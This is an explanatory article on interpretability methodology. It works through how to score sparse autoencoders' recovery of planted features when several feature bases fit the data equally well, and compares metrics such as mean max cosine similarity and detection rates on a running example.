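# Scoring the recovery of planted features when several feature bases are equally correct

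## What is compared when planted features are scored?

A feature recovery score measures how well an automatic method has found the features that an experimenter planted in artificial data. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use these scores to check their feature-finding methods before relying on them with a real model. The planted features are often only one of several sets that fit the data equally well. Researchers who accept only the planted set will reject a method that correctly finds another, but if they score too leniently, they will accept a method that finds a wrong one.

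### A data point as a sum of features

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the usual working picture of such points. A feature is some property of the input, say that the text is French, and it has a direction in the space. A data point is then a sum:

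x = a1·f1 + a2·f2 + … + am·fm

The f's are the feature directions, and the a's are the coefficients. Each coefficient measures how strongly its feature is present in this one data point, and is zero when the feature does not fire. Computing a coefficient may be complicated, for example when the feature is whether a text is French. Only the last step, from coefficients to data point, is linear in this picture.

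The number of features, m, can exceed the number of dimensions, n. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but it can fit far more that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when features fired often, but stored more when features fired rarely. Storing more than two caused some interference, because one feature firing then looks like a faint firing of its neighbours. This arrangement is called superposition, and it causes little interference as long as few features fire at once.

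A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this packing. Its first half, the encoder, computes a list of activations z from the data point. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the data point from that list:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The W's are matrices, the b's are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets some entries to zero. The simplest choice for σ is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Training brings the rebuilt point x̂ close to x while keeping the number, or the total size, of the non-zero activations small. It produces a learned dictionary, the set of directions in the columns of W_dec, and gives each learned feature an activation for every data point, which serves as an estimate of a coefficient. The researcher hopes that the learned features are the f's and the activations are the a's,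 but the training objective includes neither.

### Why researchers plant features

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so nobody can directly check whether a method has found them. Researchers therefore choose a set of directions, called the planted features, and write a generator that makes each data point by multiplying these directions by random coefficients and adding the results. The feature-finding method receives only the data points, and the experimenter compares the features it returns with the planted ones.

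In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show that SAEs that reconstruct data equally well can recover very different shares of the planted features. They planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 firing in each data point, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 learned features each. In the more realistic of their two settings, where some features fired far more often than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. The TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, recovered 43% of the planted features. The other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the features that fire most.

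### Directions or coefficients

The experimenter can hold two different things against each other, and each has its customary measure.

For directions the measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. Many scores take the absolute value, so a direction and its opposite count as a match.

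For coefficients the measure is usually the Pearson correlation. The experimenter runs a sample of data points through the method, writes down the planted coefficient and the learned activation for each point, and computes

r = cov(a, z) / (sd(a) · sd(z))

that is, the covariance of the two lists over the product of their standard deviations. A planted feature with coefficients 0, 0, 2, 1 on four data points and a learned feature with activations 0, 0, 6, 3 have correlation 1. The correlation is itself a cosine: subtract from each list its own mean, treat the two lists as vectors with one entry per data point, and take the cosine between them. So both measures ignore a change of scale, and the correlation ignores a constant shift as well.

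Comparing directions and comparing activations can give different results for the same learned feature, because the direction is stored in the SAE's decoder while the activations are computed by its encoder, and one can be accurate when the other is not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) measured both in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on planted features, scoring how well directions matched and how well each activation detected the firing of its planted feature. When they made the coefficients vary more in size, the directions matched better and detection got worse for every type of SAE they trained. Their explanation is that strong firings make a direction stand out, while weak firings become hard to tell from interference. Korznikov and colleagues compared only directions. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), a study of how recovery metrics fail, uses only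 coefficients. A recovery score means little unless the reader knows whether directions or activations were compared.

### Five ways to differ from the planted basis

Suppose a method returns something other than the planted list. Much of what can happen follows from one line of algebra. Put the planted directions side by side as the columns of a matrix F and stack the coefficients in a vector a, so that x = Fa. Then for any invertible matrix M,

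x = Fa = (FM)(M⁻¹a)

The new directions FM with the new coefficients M⁻¹a produce exactly the same data point. Reconstruction cannot favour one over the other.

In the mildest case, reordering, M shuffles the columns, so the same features appear under different numbers. Scaling multiplies each direction by its own non-zero factor and divides the coefficient by that factor; a negative factor also flips the sign. Joshi and colleagues illustrate scaling and sign flips with an electrical circuit described by temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. A method that reports 2T, −R, 0.5I and 3V has found all four quantities, but in different units and with one sign reversed. Rotation goes further by rigidly turning a set of perpendicular directions, so that each new direction is a mixture of several old directions and each new coefficient is a mixture of several old coefficients.

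Splitting and merging change the number of features. In a split, several learned features together represent one planted feature. Each may fire on only some of the occasions when the planted feature is active, or they may carry it jointly. In the circuit example, two learned quantities z1 and z2 together determine the voltage through V = √(z1² + z2²), although neither predicts it alone. In a merge, one learned feature represents several planted ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect merging wherever an SAE has fewer learned features than the data has planted ones, because a mixture of two features that often fire together lowers the reconstruction error more than either feature on its own.

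Reorderings, scalings and rotations each form what mathematicians call a group, which makes them convenient to handle. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (Duong, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lists the three conditions: doing nothing belongs to the set, every change in the set has an inverse in the set, and two changes in a row amount to a single change in the set. These are the conditions needed to call answers equivalent. Without the inverse, dictionary P could count as equivalent to Q while Q did not count as equivalent to P. Without the last condition, P could match Q and Q match R while P did not match R.

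Splits and merges do not form groups. A merge destroys information that no later step can recover. A split need not destroy information (if only one copy is active at a time, summing the copies' activations restores the planted coefficient), but it lengthens the list of features, so its inverse is a merge, not another split. An experimenter who wants the score to tolerate splits has to specify that separately and decide how much to tolerate.

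*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives the general rule that a measure's score should stay the same under changes that count as leaving a representation equivalent, and should change under all others. Which changes count depends on the case. The survey's example is a set of word vectors whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating the vectors preserves every distance and angle, but the axes no longer match those opposites.

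The five changes do not cover every outcome, since a method can simply fail. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on planted features that fire together, which should make merging likely. None recovered the full planted dictionary or merged features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical learned direction had a cosine of only 0.5–0.7 with the nearest planted one, and far too many learned features fired at once.

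### The running example

One small generator is enough to show all five changes. It has four planted features, d1 to d4, which are perpendicular unit vectors in a four-dimensional space. The ambiguity arises even though the features are not in superposition.

The features d1 and d2 fire independently, each with a small probability, and their coefficients are never negative. The features d3 and d4 always fire together, with coefficients cos θ and sin θ. The angle θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2π, so the pair of coefficients is a random point on the unit circle. Together, d3 and d4 form a block, which is a group of planted features for which the data determine the shared plane but not the axes within it.

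There is evidence for blocks in real models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or that never fire together. By that definition, d3 and d4 form one two-dimensional feature, while d1 and d2 are two separate features because they are independent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, apply the same idea to the sum for a data point, replacing each direction with a subspace and each coefficient with a low-dimensional vector in that subspace.

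The uniform circle is an idealisation, though. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) re-examined the weekday circle and found seven separate states with little between them. Neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, but mentioning a time of day moved the representation by at most about 6 degrees, about as far as non-temporal phrases such as "very rainy" did. If a generator planted seven clusters instead of a uniform circle, the choice of axes might not be as free.

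Now take five learned dictionaries that a method might return.

| Dictionary | Learned features | Change from the planted basis |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3·d4, 2·d2, 3·d3, ½·d1 | reordered and rescaled |
| B | d1, d2, (d3+d4)/√2, (d4−d3)/√2 | d3 and d4 turned by 45 degrees within their plane |
| C | d1, d1 again, d2, d3, d4 | d1 split into two copies, each firing on half of its occasions |
| D | (d1+d2)/√2, d3, d4 | d1 and d2 merged |
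| E | (d1+d2)/√2, (d2−d1)/√2, d3, d4 | d1 and d2 turned by 45 degrees within their plane |

In one example data point, d1 fires with coefficient 2, d2 stays at zero, and the block fires at an angle of 30 degrees, so the planted coefficients are 2, 0, 0.87 and 0.50.

Dictionary A describes this point with activations 0.17, 0, 0.29 and 4. These are the planted coefficients in a different order and different units, so A is as good an answer as the planted basis. Dictionary B gives 2, 0, 0.97 and −0.26. The last two numbers are the point's position on the same circle, measured from axes rotated by 45 degrees. Because the circle is uniform, no orientation of the axes is preferred, so B is also as good as the planted basis.

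Dictionary E applies the same 45-degree turn to the other plane, and it also rebuilds the point exactly. Its activations for the first plane are 1.41 and −1.41, so it needs two features, one with a negative coefficient, where the generator used one with a positive coefficient. E is wrong because its features lose the rare, non-negative, independent firing that distinguished d1 and d2. Dictionary D is more crudely wrong because its merged feature gets activation 1.41, which rebuilds one unit each of d1 and d2 instead of two units of d1. A data point with d1 and d2 swapped would get the same activation.

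An ordinary SAE would be unlikely to return either B or the planted basis, because a ReLU cannot output the negative activations that both bases need to represent a circle around the origin. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on points spread uniformly around one circle. With two learned features, the SAE used both on every point and relied on the constant offset to move the reconstructed circle back to the centre. With ten, the learned directions spread out around the circle, with no natural choice among them. B is best read as the output of a method that allows signed activations, and it isolates the rotation from an SAE's other effects on a circle.

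The verdict on C depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If they only want to know whether the method found the direction d1, it succeeded, since it learned two copies of it. If they want a single learned feature that detects d1, perhaps to monitor it or switch it off, neither copy is enough, because each misses half of the occasions on which d1 fires.

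## Which changes of basis does the generator leave undetermined?

Dictionaries B and E rotate different planes by the same 45 degrees. Both reconstruct every data point exactly, but only B is as good as the planted basis, so the difference must be in the coefficients. We can use a general rule to work out, from a generator's assumptions, which changes of basis its data can rule out.

### Identifiability up to a class

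A statistical model is identifiable if no two parameter settings produce the same distribution of data. No feature model is identifiable in this sense, because renumbering the features changes the parameters but not the distribution. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual fix, which is to define in advance which settings count as equivalent and require only that settings with the same distribution be equivalent.

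Joshi and colleagues write the condition for a method's output. The generator is a function g from coefficients to data points, and the method's encoder is a function f from data points to activations. Applying one after the other gives a function h that turns planted coefficients directly into learned activations:

h = f ∘ g

The method has identified the coefficients up to a class G if h belongs to G. Joshi and colleagues list three standard choices of G: reorderings and rescalings, invertible linear maps plus a constant shift, and maps that reorder the coefficients and then apply a separate nonlinear function to each one.

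None of these choices fits the running example. The first and last exclude B because it mixes two coefficients, even though B is correct. The linear class includes B, but it also includes E, which is incorrect. The experimenter therefore has to derive the class from the generator.

### Two sets and their overlap

*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) specifies a model by a set F of permitted mixing functions, which turn coefficients into data, and a set P of permitted coefficient distributions.

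Suppose two groups fit the same data perfectly, one with mixing function f_a and the other with f_b. To convert the first group's coefficients into the second's, compute the data point with f_a and then run f_b backwards:

z → f_b⁻¹(f_a(z))

This conversion is built from two permitted mixing functions, so it belongs to a set that Xi and Bloem-Reddy call A(F). It also turns one permitted coefficient distribution into another, so it belongs to a second set, A(P). They prove that the changes the data leave undetermined are exactly the ones in both sets:

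A(model) = A(F) ∩ A(P)

Adding an assumption about the mixing or the coefficients can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. If the generator may use any invertible matrix of directions, A(F) contains every invertible matrix, so only assumptions about the coefficient distribution can narrow the overlap.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy illustrate this with two classical linear models. Factor analysis assumes the coefficients are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Stretching them changes this distribution but rotating them does not, so the model determines their scale but not their rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) allows any independent non-Gaussian coefficients, whatever their size, which leaves scale undetermined but rules out rotations.

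### From coefficients to classes

The features d1 and d2 fire independently, and their coefficients are far from Gaussian because they are zero most of the time. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves that such features are determined up to order, sign and scale. A constant shift of a coefficient is also undetermined, because the model's offset can absorb it. The proof shows that if another basis also has independent coefficients, each of its directions either is parallel to a planted direction or has a Gaussian coefficient. E's direction (d1+d2)/√2 is parallel to no planted direction, and its activation is usually zero, so it is not Gaussian. E's activations therefore cannot be independent.

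Suppose d1 and d2 each fire on 5% of data points. Both of E's activations for this plane are non-zero whenever either planted feature fires, which is on 9.75% of points. Two independent features that fired that often would both fire on only 0.95% of points. E also raises the average number of active features in the plane from 0.10 to 0.195, and it needs negative activations. An experimenter who has stated that features are independent, sparse or non-negative can therefore reject E. Checking correlations would not be enough if d1 and d2 have equal variance, because E's two activations are then uncorrelated despite being dependent. If the two coefficients were instead independent Gaussians of equal variance, E would be as good as the planted basis.

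The generator determines sign and scale only under further assumptions. Replacing d1 by −d1 makes its coefficient negative, so requiring non-negative coefficients rules out the flip. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a theoretical study of SAEs, assumes non-negativity, arguing that the opposite of a feature's direction often stands for a quite different concept. Rescaling is detectable only if the experimenter has fixed the size of the coefficients or the length of the directions. A fully specified distribution can also fix the order, since swapping d1 and d2 changes the distribution if d1 fires on 5% of points and d2 on 2%. Experimenters normally treat reordering as harmless anyway, because the numbering of a learned dictionary is arbitrary.

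B's coefficients for the block are cos(θ − 45°) and sin(θ − 45°). Since θ is uniform, θ − 45° is too, so B's coefficients have exactly the same distribution as the planted ones. The same is true for every other rotation or reflection of the plane. Stretching one axis does not preserve the distribution, because it turns the circle into an ellipse.

If the generator produced seven clusters instead of a uniform circle, like the weekday states that Gupta and colleagues found, it would leave far fewer changes of basis undetermined. If the clusters were evenly spaced and equally frequent, only the seven rotations by multiples of about 51 degrees and seven reflections would remain, and B would be wrong. Gupta and colleagues measured uneven spacing, which would rule out even those rotations.

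An experimenter might instead state only that the block is independent of everything else. Independent subspace analysis works in this setting, looking for independent groups of coefficients. According to *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, the data then don't determine the order of the subspaces or the basis inside each, which can undergo any invertible change. Requiring the coefficients to be uncorrelated with variance 1 limits the changes inside each subspace to rotations and reflections.

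An experimenter can easily allow the larger class by accident, by declaring every rotation of the block and every rescaling of a single direction harmless. Two harmless changes in a row must also be harmless, and rotations and rescalings together produce every invertible matrix. Two almost parallel directions in the plane of d3 and d4 would then count as a perfect recovery of the block. Allowing only one common scale for the whole block avoids this. Dictionary A still passes, because it multiplies d3 and d4 by the same factor, 3, and swapping them is a reflection.

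Merging is undetectable in one special case. If d2 always fired with half the coefficient of d1, the two would contribute

a1·d1 + ½a1·d2 = a1·(d1 + ½d2)

which is a single feature with a single direction. Had d1 and d2 always fired with equal coefficients, dictionary D would have been correct. Always firing together is not enough, however. The features d3 and d4 do so, but their ratio varies with θ, so no single direction can replace them. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, who prove that SAEs can be nearly identifiable up to order and sign, assume that no two features always fire together. This removes the undetectable merge, but it also puts the running example's block outside their theorem. A strong correlation short of a fixed ratio need not cause a merge in practice either: *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows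 that a dictionary can be optimal and still keep two very highly correlated features apart.

The complete class for the running example allows any order, a separate positive scale for d1 and for d2, and any rotation or reflection of the block with one common scale. It excludes mixing between d1, d2 and the block.

### When there are more features than dimensions

Xi and Bloem-Reddy assume that different coefficients always give different data points. Superposition breaks this assumption. For example, if the feature directions in a plane are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the point (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two and √2 times the third.

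Limiting how many features may fire at once can restore uniqueness. If at most one feature fires per point in this example, only the third direction explains (1, 1). *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) covers the general case, where at most k of m features fire. It shows that if any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, there are datasets whose k-sparse description is unique up to the order and scale of the features. The proof uses k·C(m, k)² data points, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. For Korznikov and colleagues' generator, which has 3,200 features and roughly 20 firing at once, that is about 10¹⁰⁴ points. This number is sufficient and may be far more than necessary, but a theorem of this kind offers little assurance about a real training run.

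Forré's result on directions also holds in superposition, as long as the coefficients are independent and non-Gaussian and no two directions are parallel. The coefficients are less well determined. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary for which two encoders reconstruct the data equally well but activate different features for some of the same points. Comparing directions and comparing activations may therefore require different classes.

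### Splits need a separate decision

A split changes the number of features, so no invertible matrix describes it and the overlap rule does not apply. In dictionary C, the data point is the same whichever copy of d1 carries the coefficient. Forré adds up the coefficients of parallel directions and keeps one direction before applying any identifiability theorem. Under that convention, C is a redundant way of writing the planted basis.

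Sparsity does not exclude C, because only one copy fires at a time, so the number of active features and their total activation stay the same. A limit of four learned features would exclude it. So would requiring the learned features to fire independently, because the copies never fire together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) shows that, under its conditions, no dictionary that describes the data exactly has a shorter description length (a measure of how economically it describes the inputs) than the true one, and any smaller exact dictionary has at least twice the true one's description length. A larger dictionary can still match the true one's description length, so splits remain possible unless dictionary size is also limited.

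The training objective is a poor way to decide which bases count as correct. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features gets a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. The extra features don't correspond to any finer structure in the generator.

Sparsity can also favour a basis that plainly differs from the planted one. Suppose that d2 fires only when d1 does, as "dog" fires only when "animal" does, and that their coefficients are equal when both fire. A dictionary containing d1 and (d1+d2)/√2 reconstructs every point with one active feature, while the planted basis sometimes needs two. Its version of d1 does not fire on dogs. Researchers call this absorption, and the survey gives the general result that it lowers the sparsity penalty without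 changing reconstruction. An experimenter who chooses between bases by sparsity would have to prefer the absorbed one here.

### Two theories that declare their class

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say an SAE fully recovers the planted features if its activations equal the planted coefficients "up to index reordering and zero padding". The learned features may come in any order, and any surplus ones must stay at zero. Cui et al. allow the padding because nobody knows the true number of features in practice.

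Their class leaves out rescaling, which it can do because the SAE uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. Multiplying a feature's weights by c multiplies its contribution to the reconstruction by c², so a wrong scale causes an error. Cui and colleagues prove that the planted solution is unique in the limit where features almost never fire, provided that there are as many learned features as planted ones and no two planted directions have a positive cosine. When features fire more often, those that share dimensions can shrink or vanish from the activations.

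Dictionary C fails this definition because its second copy of d1 is active and so does not count as padding. It passes the definition in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, which lets the learned directions fall into groups, one per planted feature, as long as a non-negative combination of the directions in each group points almost exactly along the planted direction. Both definitions are legitimate, and because each is written down, a reader can see why C passes one and fails the other. Neither was designed for blocks, since Cui and colleagues assume independent coefficients and *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* requires that features rarely fire together.

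### Equivalent data, different purposes

A serious objection to judging bases by the data alone is that researchers look for features in order to understand a network, and its computation may distinguish between bases that fit the data equally well. Suppose a later layer depends on d3 but not on d4, even though the uniform circle has no preferred axis. In the planted basis, one feature explains what the layer does. In B, d3 is the difference of the two learned block features divided by √2, so the explanation needs both.

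Nelson and colleagues argue that if interpretability research assumes a network has one true mechanism, two SAEs that suggest different mechanisms cannot both be correct. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises a similar worry about splits, which is that narrow components can reconstruct a network's behaviour on a small part of the data without existing in its computation. Its method decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations. It ended with 6,500–7,000 active components regardless of its capacity, while the activation-based dictionaries used for comparison kept splitting.

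The objection also applies to the planted list. A network trained on planted features may merge or rearrange them internally, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a dictionary can then differ from the generator's list and still describe the network correctly.

Even without a network, users can need different levels of description. In Joshi and colleagues' circuit, two laws tie together the temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V:

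R = R0·(1 + α(T − T0))

V = I·R

R0 is the resistance at a reference temperature T0, and α is the fractional increase in resistance per degree above T0. Suppose R0 is 100 ohms and α is 0.004 per degree. If the circuit is 25 degrees above T0 and carries 0.2 amperes, R must be 110 ohms and V must be 22 volts. The temperature law determines R from T, and Ohm's law then determines V from I and R, so the four factors T, I, R and V have only two degrees of freedom.

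A method that returns only T and I loses no information. A method that returns all four is also correct, including its feature for V, even though V follows from the others. But a technician who has to watch for excess voltage would want V itself, and getting it from T and I takes a multiplication, which no linear change of basis can perform. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

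Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable if it gives the same result for every model that fits the data equally well. In the running example, B is good enough for measuring the angle between two data points within the block, because the angle is the same in B as in the planted basis. It is not good enough for adding 1 to the block's first coefficient, because the first axis points in a different direction in each basis.

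An experimenter who cares about more than the data has to explicitly narrow the class of allowed changes of basis, and can do so with the same overlap rule. If a change of basis must also leave d3, the direction the later layer uses, in place, the only rotations and reflections of the block that remain are changing nothing and flipping the sign of d4. B is then wrong because it moves d3, which anyone can check. If the synthetic data come with no such layer and no stated task, nothing in the generator justifies giving B a lower score.

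## What does mean max cosine similarity reward?

Dictionary B is as good as the planted basis and dictionary E is wrong, so a recovery score ought to separate them. Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), one of the oldest scores in research on SAEs, gives both of them 0.854. To compute it, find the learned feature closest to each planted feature and average the cosines:

MMCS = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, gⱼ)

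The f's are the m planted features and the g's are the learned ones. In B, d1 and d2 each have an exact match, while d3 and d4 each lie 45 degrees from the nearest learned feature, so the mean is (1 + 1 + 0.707 + 0.707)/4. In E, d1 and d2 lack an exact match instead, and the sum is the same.

### The 2022 report

Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, introduced MMCS in 2022, in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether a simple SAE could find planted features. They planted 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five firing in each data point and some firing more often than others. They took the best match for each planted feature because learned features come in no particular order and their number may differ from the number of planted ones.

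The SAE found the features when the sparsity penalty, which sets how strongly training discourages large activations, was in the right range. With 512 learned features, MMCS was high for penalties between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. When the penalty was too small, the SAE could reconstruct the data well and still recover the features poorly. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than the planted one also recovered nearly all the planted features, but they needed larger penalties and their MMCS was slightly lower.

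Conjecture also used MMCS where no features had been planted, by comparing a smaller learned dictionary with a larger one. Conjecture reasoned that correct dictionaries would agree with each other and incorrect ones would not. For a small language model, the MMCS never rose above about 0.4. This reasoning fails if several dictionaries are correct. The planted basis and dictionary B are both correct, but their MMCS is 0.854.

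Readers commenting on the report asked to see the distribution of the best-match cosines as well as their mean. A middling mean can arise because every feature is partly found, or because some are fully found and others not at all. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, a later post from the same line of work, plotted this distribution for dictionaries trained on a small language model. When a dictionary of 1,024 features was matched against one of 8,192, the cosines had one peak near 1 and another near 0.3, and the values below 0.5 looked almost exactly like those of random vectors. Hardly any features have a cosine near the mean of such a distribution. Plascencia's SAEs are an example of the first case, because they typically learned directions only partly aligned with a planted one.

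### Counting features above a threshold

An alternative to averaging is to count how many planted features were found. Researchers in dictionary learning, an older field of signal processing that works on the same problem, call the feature directions atoms. They count a planted atom as found if its absolute cosine with some learned atom exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.99, which allows an error of about 8 degrees. The detection rate is the share of planted atoms found.

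*On the Need for Metrics in Dictionary Learning Assessment* (Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif, 2014) describes two versions of this rate. The first pairs each planted atom with a different learned atom. The second lets several atoms share a match, so it needs two numbers. Recall is the share of planted atoms that have a close enough learned atom, and precision is the share of learned atoms that have a close enough planted atom. MMCS is like recall without the threshold. It does not measure precision, so a dictionary that contains every planted feature scores 1 even if it also contains many features that match nothing planted.

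Chevallier and colleagues tested the detection rate in a recovery experiment. They generated 1,500 signals, each combining three of 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions, and added noise at three levels. A standard algorithm then learned a dictionary in 25 iterations, starting from randomly chosen signals. With a threshold of 0.99, the detection rate stayed flat during the first iterations, then jumped and fluctuated. At the highest noise level, no atoms counted as detected. Precision and recall behaved almost the same way as the detection rate.

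Their own measure has no threshold. It started above zero and gave similar values at all three noise levels. They count both facts in its favour, but neither is clearly an advantage. The starting dictionary consisted of signals, each a mixture of three atoms, and an equal mixture of three perpendicular atoms has a cosine of 0.58 with each of them. Some of the initial score therefore came from mixtures that the algorithm had not yet begun to separate. And if noise made the learned atoms worse, the score should have fallen as noise increased. The experiment does show that a detection rate of zero can mean either that a dictionary is slightly off everywhere or that it is useless.

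The feature recovery rate in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* is also a recall with a threshold, but the threshold depends on the planted features. If θ is the angle between the two closest planted features, then a planted feature counts as recovered when some learned feature lies within a third of that angle:

threshold = cos(θ/3)

The threshold is meant to keep the cones around the planted features from overlapping, so that no learned feature can count towards two planted ones. One of the paper's experiments used 4,096 random planted features in 128 dimensions. The closest pair in such a set is typically about 64 degrees apart, so the threshold is about 0.93. A learned feature with a cosine of 0.95 would count as a success at that threshold but as a failure at 0.99, so detection rates are comparable only if they use comparable thresholds.

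The SAE in that experiment had 16,384 learned features and a recovery rate close to 1. The rate doesn't account for the 12,000 or so surplus features. The paper separately reports how many learned features fire on each data point, and finds that the surplus features are largely inactive.

In the running example, the planted features are perpendicular, so the rule accepts anything within 30 degrees. B still fails, because its block features are 45 degrees from the planted ones. But if E had turned d1 and d2 by only 20 degrees, all four planted features would count as recovered, even though the two features learned in place of d1 and d2 would be mixtures that the generator rules out. A threshold on the angle between learned and planted features can't permit a large turn in the plane of d3 and d4 while forbidding a small turn in the plane of d1 and d2.

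### The five changes

The table gives MMCS in both directions, along with recall and precision at a threshold of 0.99.

| Dictionary | Verdict from the generator | MMCS, planted to learned | MMCS, learned to planted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reordered, rescaled) | correct | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| B (block rotated) | correct | 0.854 | 0.854 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| C (d1 split) | depends on the purpose | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
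| D (d1 and d2 merged) | wrong | 0.854 | 0.902 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| E (d1 and d2 rotated) | wrong | 0.854 | 0.854 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Reordering has no effect on any of these numbers, which is as it should be. Length has no effect either.

Sign is harder to handle. If a method returns −d1 in place of d1, signed cosines give d1 a best match of 0 and the whole dictionary an MMCS of 0.75, while absolute cosines give an MMCS of 1. Neither version suits the running example, because absolute cosines miss the error of flipping d1 and signed cosines penalize the harmless flip of d3. Absolute cosines also cause trouble when two planted features point in opposite directions, since a single learned feature then counts as a perfect match for both. The feature recovery rate can have the same problem, because it sets its threshold from signed cosines but accepts features by their absolute cosines.

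Rotation always lowers MMCS, except for rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, which only reorder the axes and flip signs. With absolute cosines, rotating a block by 45 degrees lowers the score to 0.854, and rotating it by a random angle gives 0.95 on average. If a method found the plane of d3 and d4 perfectly every time but picked its axes at random, its scores would vary between 0.854 and 1 from run to run, and a researcher could easily mistake this variation for instability in training.

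When the angles differ, MMCS can rank E above B instead of tying them. If E turned d1 and d2 by 20 degrees, its MMCS would be 0.97, well above B's. A researcher choosing between the two methods by MMCS would then wrongly pick E.

In C, both copies of d1 have a cosine of 1 with the planted d1, and the score uses only one of them. Conjecture acknowledged that MMCS doesn't account for redundant copies. Precision doesn't reveal them either, because each copy is close to a planted feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this separately with feature uniqueness. They match each learned feature to its closest planted feature, then divide the number of distinct planted features matched by the number of learned features. The five learned features in C match four planted ones, which gives 0.8. An MMCS of 1 is the right score for C if an experimenter only wants the direction d1, but it is too high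 if they want a detector. No comparison of directions could correct it, because the fault is in the activations.

A learned feature that merges several planted features still earns partial credit. If it mixes k perpendicular planted features equally, its cosine with each is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.5 for four. D scores higher in the learned-to-planted direction because only one of its three learned features is bad, but that feature merges two of the four planted features. So the learned-to-planted direction, which would expose surplus features, is more lenient towards merging.

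Matching in both directions, from planted to learned features and back, does not help with rotation. Chevallier and colleagues discuss an earlier distance that averages the best-match angles over all planted and all learned atoms. It is 22.5 degrees for both B and E. B and E contain the same set of cosines between individual planted and learned features, attached to different planted features. Any score built only from these cosines will have this problem unless the experimenter also specifies which planted features form a block.

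### Does a length ratio fill the gap?

Two papers from 2025 report a measure of length beside MMCS. Both are about parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components. The mean L2 ratio takes the learned component that best matches each planted direction, divides its length by the planted length, and averages:

ML2R = (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖g_best(i)‖ / ‖fᵢ‖

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tested its method on small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, one with five features in two dimensions and one with 40 features in ten. MMCS was 0.998 and 0.996, but the length ratios were 0.893 and 0.935, so the components pointed the right way but were about 7–11% too short. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey used a different training method on the same two networks and on two variants with an extra layer. MMCS was 1.000 in all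 four cases, and the length ratios were between 0.992 and 1.031. MMCS alone would have shown almost no difference between the methods.

The ratio is informative here because the components must add up to the network's original weights, which fixes their lengths. But it can mislead. If a method splits one weight column into two identical halves, MMCS is 1 and the ratio for that column is 0.5, which a researcher would mistake for shrinkage. Errors can also cancel because the ratio is a mean. If one component has half its proper length and another has one and a half times its proper length, their ratios average to 1.

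With planted features in activations, the ratio has no correct value unless the experimenter has fixed the scale. Dictionary A is correct, and its length ratios are ½, 2, 3 and 3, with a mean of 2.125. A dictionary containing d1, d2, d3 and 2·d4 is wrong because it stretches only one axis of the block, yet its mean ratio is 1.25, much closer to 1. The ratios for d3 and d4 distinguish the two dictionaries, since they are equal in A (3 and 3) but not in the stretched dictionary (1 and 2). An experimenter can check this only by looking at the separate ratios and knowing that d3 and d4 belong to the same block.

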